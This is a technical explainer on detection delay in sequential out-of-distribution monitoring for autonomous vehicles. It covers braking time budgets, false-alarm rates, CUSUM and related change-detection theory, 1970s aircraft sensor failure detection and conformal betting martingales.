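# Detection Delay in Sequential Out-of-Distribution Detection for Autonomous Systems

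## The time between a shift in the inputs and a hazard

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing, while a machine is running, that its inputs no longer resemble the data its software was trained on. Detection delay is the time between the change in the inputs and the alarm. This delay matters a great deal for a car or an aircraft, because the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor gathers evidence, but it hardly matters for software that sorts photographs.

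A learned component is a neural network or other trained model used for perception, prediction or control in a vehicle, such as a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Engineers train the component on a finite set of examples and test it on more examples of the same kind. Good test results are evidence of how it will perform on future inputs only while those inputs follow the same distribution as the test examples.

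*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists ways the inputs can shift: a camera starts to produce blurred images, its mounting degrades and vibrates, or rain or fog is heavier than the designers planned for. The review classifies these as covariate shift, in which p(x), the distribution of inputs x, changes while p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label y, stays the same. The usual example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

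A related concept is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. This differs from what the component has learned. Hodge and colleagues point out that a rare traffic sign can belong to the domain even if the model has not learned it, while a Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. This lack of agreement affects how studies measure delay.

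### Anomaly scores, and why one frame is not enough

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that a monitor has to detect the component's errors indirectly, because the true answer (whether a pedestrian is really there) is not available on the road. The component's own confidence is a poor guide. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

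Monitors compute an anomaly score for each frame, which grows as the input looks less like the training data. A common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) trained autoencoders on normal driving and used the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels as the score. They then fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and set the threshold at the value that only a small fraction of normal scores, such as 1%, should exceed.

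Stocco and Calzana don't raise the alarm at the first frame above the threshold, because a single odd frame seldom affects the driving but would still trigger a false alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, had the same concern about the conformal p-value, the fraction of held-out normal examples whose scores are at least as high as the new input's. In one of their ordinary simulated runs, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which raised the evidence of a shift until the car had passed the sign. Checking single frames can also miss a problem. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, observe that a traffic forecaster's errors may be small in every frame and still accumulate.

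Most monitors judge a window of the last N frames or keep a running total. This makes them less sensitive to a single odd frame but delays detection. Suppose the score is normally 1 and rises to 3 after a shift, and the alarm sounds when the average of the last ten scores exceeds 2. A single odd frame with a score of 8 raises the average only to 1.7, so the alarm doesn't sound. But a real shift has to last six frames before the alarm sounds, whereas a rule that checked each frame against the same threshold would react to the first.

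### The time budget

The onset is when the inputs stop following the training distribution. The detection delay is the time from the onset to the alarm. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the hazard that would follow if nothing were done. The fallback is the safe action taken after the alarm, such as braking, aborting a landing or handing control to a person.

The alarm comes in time if

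detection delay + computing time + fallback time < time from onset to hazard.

Computing time is a separate term in the sum because many studies count the delay in frames and leave out the time taken to process the last frame. Fallback time here means the minimum lead time the fallback needs to avert the hazard.

For example, a car might be travelling at 26.9 m/s (97 km/h), 97.6 m from a stopped car, when the shift begins. These figures come from a braking simulation by Cai and Koutsoukos. If full braking slows the car at 8 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/2a = 26.9²/16, or about 45 m. The car covers the remaining 52 m or so in 1.9 s, so full braking must begin within that time. At 20 frames a second, the monitor has at most 38 frames to detect the shift.

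Without braking, the car would hit the other car after 3.6 s, and the budget must allow a lead time of 1.7 s for braking. This is shorter than the 3.4 s the car needs to stop, because braking also delays the collision. If full braking begins even 0.1 s too late, the car still hits the other car at about 6.6 m/s, and the impact speed rises to almost 15 m/s, more than half the original speed, if braking begins 0.5 s too late.

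The 1.9 s margin also assumes that the road has good grip. Rain that interferes with a camera also makes asphalt slippery. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s², its stopping distance grows to 72 m and the margin shrinks to 0.9 s. Slower fallbacks would take longer than the time available. Stocco and Calzana reserved 50 frames, more than 4 s, for the response to an alarm in simulated cars that drove at no more than 30 mph, but in the example the collision is only 3.6 s away when the shift begins.

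A detector's computing time can be negligible or longer than the interval between frames. The faster of Cai and Koutsoukos's two detectors needed about 2 ms per frame. The slower one, at its most thorough setting, needed 75 to 79 ms, although a new frame arrived every 50 ms. They describe their execution times as much smaller than the sampling interval, which is true of the faster detector but not of the slower one at that setting. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, add that a detector that misses its deadline gives no protection, and that one sharing a graphics processor with the learned component can make that component miss its own deadlines. A slower detector may therefore make the car less safe even if it is more accurate. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that act on images and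 verbal instructions, says that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent.

An early alarm is useful only if the fallback works. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that a shared sensing or timing failure can invalidate several safeguards at once. For example, if a camera is blinded, an emergency manoeuvre that relies on that camera may fail too.

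### The car industry's version of the budget

Car engineers have long done a similar calculation using the fault-tolerant time interval, a quantity in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives its definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the fault handling interval must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval. The handling interval is the sum of the fault detection interval and the fault reaction interval, which ends in a safe state.

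The correspondence is close but only an analogy, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and in fog the camera and the network may both work as built. Hazards that arise without a malfunction fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as covering functional insufficiencies of the intended function. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) now deals specifically with systems that use AI.

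The time left for detection also depends on the choice of safe state. If the safe state is a standstill, the reaction in the braking example takes 3.4 s of the 3.6 s interval, which leaves about 0.3 s for detection instead of 1.9 s.

According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 calls for partitioning the interval but offers very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues note that engineers can record the moment of a fault exactly but judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, with an agreed threshold for each type of hazard. The interval is then the shortest time from fault to threshold. A similar method would be useful for shifted inputs, where the start of the shift is also unclear.

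### Counting false alarms

A monitor that sounded its alarm constantly would have no delay at all, so a delay figure means little without a false-alarm figure next to it. Studies use three:

- the per-frame rate p, the share of normal frames that raise an alarm;
- the per-episode rate, the share of normal test runs with at least one alarm;
- the mean time to false alarm, the average running time before an alarm when no shift has occurred.

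Guo and Su write the last one as E∞[τ], where τ is the time of the alarm and the infinity sign stands for an onset that never comes. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), defines the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal. If frames are independent and arrive at f per second, the mean time to false alarm is 1/(pf) seconds, and a run of n frames contains a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 20 frames a second this gives:

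| Per-frame rate | Chance of a false alarm in a 7 s run | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 5 s |
| 0.1% | 13% | 50 s |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 8 min 20 s |
| 1.4 per million | 0.02% | 10 hours |

At 20 frames per second, a 1% error rate would mean an alarm about every five seconds in a car, though the same rate sounds respectable for an image classifier. Limiting alarms to one in ten hours of driving requires an error rate of about 1.4 per million frames, and many drivers would still find that one alarm annoying if it came with hard braking.

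Short tests cannot establish rates like that. A hundred normal runs of 7 s add up to less than 12 minutes of driving. If none of them produces a false alarm, then at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 3% per run, or one false alarm every four minutes.

The conversions also assume that frames are independent. Yuhas and Easwaran make the same assumption in their risk model but concede that it is not strictly true. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If 1% of frames raise an alarm but always in bursts of 20, the driver is disturbed once every 100 s. Stocco and Calzana ignore repeated false alarms while the response to the first is under way, which is sensible but makes their rates hard to compare with a plain count of frames.

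The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. Stocco and Calzana treat false alarms as a matter of comfort. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a simulated pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK, rates needless braking as potentially fatal because the driver has no chance to counteract it. It limits false pedestrian detections to 0.1% per image at 10 frames a second. That would be one every 100 s in continuous use, but SMIRK uses the camera network only when radar indicates that an object is less than 4 s from collision. An out-of-distribution alarm starts the braking in Yuhas and Easwaran's design but cancels it in SMIRK, so a false alarm in SMIRK can stop the car from braking for a real pedestrian.

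### Three onsets

Delay figures depend just as much on where the clock starts, and studies start it at different moments.

Some studies measure the delay from when the input changes. Cai and Koutsoukos gradually increased a simulator's rain setting during each run and marked the onset when it passed 20 on a scale of 100, the heaviest rain in the training data. This is easy to control in a simulator, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The rain grew by between 0.1 and 0.5 per frame, so going from 20 to 25 could take anywhere from 10 to 50 frames, and part of any measured delay reflects how slowly the weather worsened. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise found, using injected faults, that detection took longer when the anomaly developed gradually into a hazard.

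A shift in the inputs does not always cause harm. In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted misleading lines on a simulated road. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, and the car crashed in 69. Whether the other 36 alarms were correct depends on whether onset is defined as the input shift or the hazard.

Other papers place the onset at the point where the component's error becomes large. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines the task as detecting deviations in prediction performance, and Guo and Su place the onset at a change in the distribution of forecasting errors. This is closer to what matters for safety, but the error is known only after the other road users have moved. A three-second forecast takes three seconds to score in full, and a delay counted along the series of errors omits that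 wait.

Stocco and Calzana measure lead time by counting backwards from the moment the vehicle becomes unsafe, which they define as a collision or leaving the road. They use this moment because they doubt that a single steering angle can be called wrong. Sinha and colleagues give a reason to distinguish between distribution shift, model error and system failure: a model can fail on rare inputs without any shift in the distribution, and an error in one component need not make the whole robot fail.

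In a hypothetical run, the rain passes the training limit at 2 s, the distance estimate goes badly wrong at 3 s, the alarm sounds at 3.5 s and the car crashes at 6 s. The alarm comes 1.5 s after the rain passes the limit, 0.5 s after the estimate goes wrong and 2.5 s before the crash. Delays measured from different onsets can be compared only if the study recorded both onsets in the same run.

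## 1954 to 1998: the mathematics of detecting a change quickly

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a solution to a problem in factory inspection. An inspector measures the parts a machine makes, and at some unknown moment the machine goes out of adjustment. The inspector wants to stop it soon afterwards without stopping it needlessly, which is the same trade-off between delay and false alarms as in a vehicle's monitor.

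Factories already used a chart devised by Walter Shewhart. The inspector averages a sample of N parts and raises the alarm if the average passes a limit set some distance from the normal mean. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this chart does not use any earlier measurements, so it can take unacceptably long to reveal a small change. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, in a test that became known as CUSUM (cumulative sum).

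### From the likelihood ratio to CUSUM

Let f₀(x) be the probability density of a measurement x while all is normal, and f₁(x) its density after the change. The evidence in one measurement is the log-likelihood ratio

s = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ).

This is positive if x is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if x is less likely. On average s is negative before the change and positive afterwards, so a running total of s drifts down while all is normal and starts to climb at the onset. CUSUM raises the alarm when the total has climbed a set height h above its lowest point so far. That height, W, follows a simple recursion:

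W₀ = 0, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ).

The monitor needs to store only one number from frame to frame. The chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* in Basseville and Nikiforov's *Detection of Abrupt Changes* (1993) gives four derivations of this rule. Page's derivation used Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up s until the total reaches either an upper threshold ("changed") or a lower one ("unchanged"). Page restarted the test from zero after every "unchanged" result. He suggested on intuitive grounds that the lower threshold should also be zero, and later proofs confirmed this.

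If the measurements are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and their mean shifts from μ₀ to μ₀ + δ, the evidence from a measurement x is s = (δ/σ²)(x − μ₀ − δ/2). With μ₀ = 0, σ = 1 and δ = 1, this is x − 0.5. In the series below, the mean shifts at frame 6, and the threshold h is 4.

| Frame | x | s = x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
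| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds at the sixth shifted frame, although even the largest number, 1.9, is less than two standard deviations from the normal mean. CUSUM also estimates the onset as the frame after the last zero. Here that is frame 6, which is correct.

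A fixed window does worse on this series. At frame 11 the sum of s over the last ten frames is 2.7, because the window still includes four normal frames that together subtract 1.9. A three-frame window contains no normal frames by then, but its sum never exceeds 2.9. In practice each window would have its own threshold, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows why it is hard to choose one length in advance. Basseville and Nikiforov describe CUSUM as a sliding window of random size, because it sums only the frames since the last reset.

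### Shiryaev's test

In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a slightly different problem, in which the engineer knows how often changes occur. Until the change happens, each new frame has the same chance ρ of being the first after it. Shiryaev's test tracks p, the probability that the change has already happened. At each new frame p first rises to q = p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for a change at that frame. Bayes' rule then gives the new value, qL/(qL + 1 − q), where L = f₁(x)/f₀(x). The alarm sounds when p passes a threshold. No other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm.

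With ρ = 1%, the series above gives p = 2% after frame 5 and 80% after frame 11. But if shifts come once in ten hours on average, at 20 frames a second, ρ is 1 in 720,000 and the same eleven numbers give p = 0.05%. The test can tolerate some error in ρ. In an example by Basseville and Nikiforov where the true value was 0.05, a setting of 0.001 was still acceptable but 0.9 was not. For a car, though, ρ is hard to estimate even roughly, because nobody knows how often the car will meet conditions missing from its training data.

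### The least worst-case delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, needed no such figure. His criterion fixes a required mean time to false alarm, γ, and compares all the rules that achieve it. The best of them has the smallest worst-case delay. In symbols, with τ the time of the alarm and n the first frame after the change, the problem is to minimise

supₙ ess sup Eₙ[(τ − n)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁] subject to E∞[τ] ≥ γ.

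Eₙ is the average over possible data when the change comes at frame n, and the plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The formula averages the delay over the data from the change onward, but takes the worst case over the time of the change and the data before it. The "ess sup" is a maximum that leaves out histories of probability zero.

CUSUM's detection delay is longest when the history before the shift leaves W at zero, the lowest value it can take. An engineer can therefore measure the worst-case delay in a simulation by starting the shift at the first frame, when W is zero.

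Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal even when false alarms are not rare. For independent frames with known densities f₀ and f₁, no other test has a smaller worst-case delay at the same mean time to false alarm.

One objection to Lorden's criterion is that it is too pessimistic. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Moustakides later showed that Lorden's delay is what an adversary could cause by watching the data and choosing the worst moment for the change. The onset of fog doesn't depend on the data in this way. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure, the average delay given that no alarm has sounded yet, still taken at the worst onset time. The Shiryaev–Roberts test, which is the limit of Shiryaev's test as ρ goes to zero, comes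 within a constant of the best possible delay on that measure. CUSUM is also optimal on it in the limit of rare false alarms, so the choice of criterion makes little difference for a vehicle that must keep false alarms rare.

The assumption that the densities are known is a more serious restriction. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out that the classical optimality results hold only for the true log-likelihood ratio. Moustakides's theorem therefore does not cover CUSUM when it runs on a substitute, such as a camera monitor's anomaly score.

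### How long the delay is

When false alarms are rare, the delay of the best test is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D,

with γ counted in frames. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a frame after the change. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

A threshold of h = ln γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. After the onset, the sum climbs by D per frame on average, so it needs about ln(γ)/D frames to reach the threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, presents the argument that no rule can do better, to a first approximation.

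For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ, D = δ²/2σ². A car that may have one false alarm in ten hours at 20 frames a second has γ = 720,000 and ln γ = 13.5. This gives:

| Shift in the mean | D per frame | Delay in frames | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 6.7 | 0.34 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 27 | 1.35 s |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 108 | 5.4 s |

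Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10)/D to the delay, which is 4.6 frames or 0.23 s in the middle row. The size of the shift matters much more, because halving it quadruples the delay. An engineer who wants faster alarms should therefore look first for an anomaly score that separates normal frames from shifted ones more clearly. In the middle row, a score with twice the separation would save a full second, whereas accepting a hundred times as many false alarms would save less than half a second.

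CUSUM detects a change much faster than checking single frames. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, a single-frame rule needs a limit 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. After a shift of one standard deviation, only about one frame in 8,900 exceeds that limit, so the average delay is more than seven minutes, compared with 1.35 s for CUSUM.

The formula leaves out a constant that doesn't depend on γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's test for a shift of one standard deviation with ρ = 0.01, and at low false-alarm probabilities the delays were about four frames longer than the corresponding formula gives. At 20 frames a second, that adds 0.2 s.

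It also gives only an average, and a safety case must account for the slow runs. The monitor in the braking example had at most 38 frames. The average delay of 27 frames is within that limit, but the sum climbs unevenly. About one run in seven takes longer than 38 frames if the sum is treated as a continuous random walk with the same average climb and the same spread. On the wet road, where the margin was 0.9 s, or 18 frames, even the average delay is too long. The shift would have to be at least 1.2 standard deviations for the average delay to fit.

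### Correlated frames

All these figures assume that each frame brings independent evidence, but neighbouring camera frames are too alike for that.

Suppose that the 20 correlated frames in each second carry only as much information as two independent observations. Ten hours then contain 72,000 observations, and ln γ falls to 11.2. The test needs about 22 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Collecting them takes 11 s, whereas the car in the braking example would have crashed after 3.6 s.

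A correlation of about 0.82 between neighbouring frames, which isn't extreme, is enough to produce this in the simplest model, where each score depends on the past only through the previous score. A faster camera wouldn't help much, because neighbouring frames would be even more alike.

Ignoring the correlation is even worse. By a rough calculation, an engineer who assumed independent frames and kept the threshold at 13.5 would get false alarms less than a minute apart on average, instead of ten hours apart, because harmless runs of high scores would repeatedly push the sum over the threshold.

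Statisticians extended the theory to dependent data. Nikiforov's *Cumulative sums for detection of changes in characteristics of a random process* (1979) adapted Page's test to autocorrelated series and derived approximations for the delay and the mean time to false alarm. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai proved a much more general result. His version of CUSUM replaces f₀ and f₁ with conditional densities, which measure how likely a frame is given all the frames before it. If the average evidence per frame after the change converges to a number I, the best possible delay is about ln(γ)/I. This has the same form as the earlier result, with I in place of D, but the user has to supply the conditional densities. Veeravalli and Banerjee add that computing them requires the entire history of observations unless the dependence extends back only a fixed number of steps.

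### A shift of unknown size

CUSUM also needs f₁, but an engineer seldom knows in advance how far the scores will move. The next table gives approximate results for a test set for a shift of one standard deviation when the real shift is different, again with a threshold of 13.5.

| Actual shift, in standard deviations | Delay if set for the actual shift | Delay if set for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 s | 0.45 s |
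| 1 | 1.35 s | 1.35 s |
| 0.5 | 5.4 s | 9 s |
| 0.25 | 22 s | 5.6 min |

A larger shift than expected does little harm, but the test fails if the shift is much smaller. Because the test subtracts 0.5 from every number, if the mean has moved by only 0.25, the sum still drifts down after the onset and reaches the threshold only by chance. Basseville and Nikiforov suggest three ways to choose the size: the smallest shift of interest, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The test is optimal only for the chosen size.

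The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which Lorden studied in the same 1971 paper, estimates the size of the shift from the data. At every frame, it finds the shift that best fits the data since each possible onset, then keeps the onset and shift with the most evidence. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the evidence for an onset n frames ago is the square of the sum of the last n numbers, divided by 2n. At frame 11 of the series above, the last six numbers give the most evidence. They add up to 7.6, so the evidence is 7.6²/12 = 4.8 and the estimated shift is 7.6/6 = 1.27.

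Lorden showed that, as false alarms become rare, the delay of this test approaches ln(γ)/D for every size of shift in the family he considered. To a first approximation, not knowing the size adds no delay. At the false-alarm rates of real systems it does add some, because searching over many possible shifts turns up more chance patterns, so the threshold must be higher.

The GLR test also takes more computation than CUSUM. It has no similar recursion, so the monitor has to keep all past frames, and the search grows with every new one. In 1998, Lai limited the search to onsets within a recent window and proved that the limited test keeps the first-order optimality of the full one, even for dependent data, if the window is long enough for the required false-alarm rate. The window has to be longer than the detection delay for the smallest shift of interest, because a shorter one would discard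 evidence before enough had accumulated. For a shift of half a standard deviation in the example above, this means more than 108 frames.

Lai's result also covers mixture tests, which average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible shifts instead of picking the best-fitting one. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) extends this approach to Shiryaev's setting, on the grounds that a single assumed value for the shift is rarely representative.

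Two alternatives need much less computation than the GLR test. In 1973, Lorden and Eisenberger approximated the test by running two CUSUMs side by side, one set for large shifts and one for small ones. The other alternative is a single CUSUM designed for the least favourable shift in a given range. It keeps the simple recursion, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report that it can do significantly better than Lorden's GLR test for some shifts when false alarms need not be extremely rare. A car's computer has little time per frame, so these alternatives seem more practical, at least when the engineer can bound the shift.

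Lai also questioned how the theory counts false alarms. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of his work, describes his proposal to limit the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m frames, instead of using the mean time to false alarm. This probability is closer to what a passenger on a single trip would want to know. Even with a mean time to false alarm of ten hours, about a tenth of one-hour trips will have a false alarm if the alarms come at random.

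### Gradual shifts

The classical theory treats the onset as a sudden jump. Basseville and Nikiforov define an abrupt change as one that happens instantaneously, or at least very fast compared with the time between measurements. At 20 frames a second, that means a small fraction of 50 ms. A stone cracking the lens meets this definition, but thickening rain does not.

When a shift is gradual, the first frames provide hardly any evidence of it. If the mean rises by r standard deviations per frame, the evidence after n frames averages about r²n³/6. Suppose the mean takes 2 s to rise by one standard deviation and then keeps rising at the same rate. Even a test designed for that exact rate would need about 2.5 s to reach the threshold of 13.5, compared with 1.35 s for a sudden jump of one standard deviation. If the same rise takes 10 s, the delay is about 7.4 s.

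The longer delay is not necessarily more dangerous. In the slower case, the mean has moved by only 0.74 standard deviations when the alarm sounds, and the learned component may still be working well. The danger depends on whether the hazard develops as slowly as the score.

An ordinary CUSUM set for a jump of one standard deviation copes fairly well with these slopes, with delays of roughly 2.6 s and 8.7 s. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) develops a test for distributions that keep changing after the onset. In one of its examples, the mean changes exponentially at an unknown rate, and a window-limited GLR test searches over the onset and the rate together. The engineer still has to specify the shape of the curve, which would be largely a guess for worsening weather.

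### Aircraft sensors in the 1970s

Aircraft engineers could write equations for how their system should behave, which gave them an advantage over anyone who monitors camera images. Alan Willsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on failure detection using such equations throughout the 1970s. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) includes an approach that applies statistical tests to the innovations of a filter. The filter, typically a Kalman filter, uses the equations of motion to predict each measurement, and the innovation is the difference between the measurement and the prediction.

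Innovations solve the problem of correlated data. An aircraft's pitch is very similar to its pitch a twentieth of a second earlier, but if the equations are right, the prediction accounts for this similarity and the remaining errors are independent. A failed sensor or jammed control surface then shows up as a pattern in the errors. In the MIT thesis *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, Chow (1976) studied the trade-offs in designing GLR tests for failures in such systems. In *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, Willsky (1984) compared methods based on these errors with methods that use several filters at once.

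*Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft* (Chow, Willsky and colleagues, 1976) applied the tests to a real aircraft, NASA's F-8, an experimental jet with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. If an aircraft has three sensors of the same type, a vote reveals the faulty one, but if it has only two, a disagreement shows that one has failed without showing which. The paper therefore used two stages. A trigger monitored the difference between the two sensors, and when it detected a failure, the second stage compared each sensor with instruments of other types, using the known physical relations between the quantities they measured.

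For that second stage, *F-8 DFBW sensor failure identification using analytic redundancy* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1977) used Wald's sequential probability ratio, the same running sum of evidence from which Page had built CUSUM. Deckert and colleagues chose it partly because it gave a continuous measure of confidence as evidence came in. Using two stages also reduced computation, because the sequential test had to run only after the two sensors disagreed.

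The team's report to NASA, *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (1978), describes successful trials on a real-time simulator and on test-flight telemetry into which Deckert and colleagues had injected sensor failures. A later version ran on board, and Deckert reports a successful flight-test programme in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*.

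These systems had to recognise a sensor whose readings differed from those of a duplicate sensor and from what the laws of motion predicted. But two cameras side by side in fog may produce matching images, and no equation of motion predicts the pixels of the next image. Without f₀ or f₁, an engineer who wants a guaranteed false-alarm rate needs a test that relies only on examples of normal data.

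## 2003 to 2026: tests that need no model of the data

CUSUM needs the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), which nobody can compute for a camera image. A colour image of 200 by 360 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, and no realistic amount of driving would provide enough data to estimate how likely each combination is. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) introduced a way to test a stream of data without densities. The test ranks each new example by counting how many of the other examples look at least as odd.

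### Conformal p-values

The rank becomes a conformal p-value. In the version that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe, the engineer sets aside n normal examples that played no part in training and computes their anomaly scores. For a new frame,

p = (number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose the nine held-out scores are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. A new frame with a score of 1.4 has two held-out scores above it, so p = 3/10 = 0.3. A frame with a score of 3 has none above it, so p = 1/10, the lowest value that nine examples allow, however odd the frame is. A p-value of 0.01 needs at least 99 held-out examples.

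If the new frame comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the chance that p is at most 0.05 is at most 5%, and the same holds for any other level. This is true for every anomaly score, even a useless one. A poor score delays the alarm but doesn't make false alarms more frequent.

A test that runs over many frames also needs the p-values to be independent. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that p-values computed from one held-out set are dependent, because an unrepresentative set distorts all of them. In *Testing randomness* (2019), Vovk ranks each frame among all the frames so far, including itself, and breaks ties at random. The p-values of normal data are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

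### Betting on small p-values

After a shift, small p-values become more common. To add up this evidence, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every frame that the p-value will be small. Each bet multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. After n frames the capital is

Sₙ = εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εpₙ^(ε−1).

The bet is fair because the average of εp^(ε−1) over p between 0 and 1 is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain while the data's distribution stays the same. A running product of fair bets is called a test martingale, and this one is the power martingale.

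Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck:

P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

If the gambler could reach 1,000 with a probability above 1/1,000, stopping there would leave them with more than their starting capital of 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. A monitor that raises the alarm at a capital of 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs. CUSUM, by contrast, is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

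With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which exceeds 1 only when p is below 0.25. The table shows how many frames it takes for the capital to grow from 1 to 1,000 if every shifted frame has the same p-value.

| p-value of each shifted frame | Factor with ε = 0.5 | Frames with ε = 0.5 | Frames with the simple mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | never | 148 |

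The last column uses the simple mixture, which avoids having to choose ε. It divides the starting capital evenly among gamblers with every ε between 0 and 1 and adds up their capital, which gives the integral of Sₙ over ε. The game is still fair, so Ville's inequality applies. The mixture takes two frames longer than the single bet when p is 0.1, but it detects a weak shift that the single bet would never detect.

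### The cost of a long clean run

These delays assume a shift at the first frame. Before a later shift, the capital shrinks on normal data. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm of each frame's factor is −0.69 − 0.5 ln p. For normal frames −ln p averages 1, so the logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.19 a frame. The bet is still fair, because rare large gains keep the expected capital constant, but over a long run the capital almost always shrinks toward zero.

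After 1,000 clean frames, or 50 s at 20 frames a second, the logarithm of the capital has fallen to about −193. If a shift then produces p-values of 0.01, each frame adds 1.61 to it, and the capital takes about 125 frames to reach 1,000. The delay is 6.2 s instead of a quarter of a second, far too long for the car in the braking example. After an hour of clean driving, the delay would be about seven minutes.

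The simple mixture is affected less, because a gambler with ε close to 1 makes tiny bets and loses very little. After the same 1,000 clean frames, its delay would be about 40 frames, which is still ten times its delay at the start.

### Restarting the bets

Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, prevented the losses from building up. They tracked

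Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + ln g(pₙ)),

where g(p) is the betting factor, such as 0.5/√p. This is Page's recursion with the logarithm of a bet in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The 1,000 clean frames no longer matter, and p-values of 0.01 again raise the alarm within five frames if the threshold is ln 1,000.

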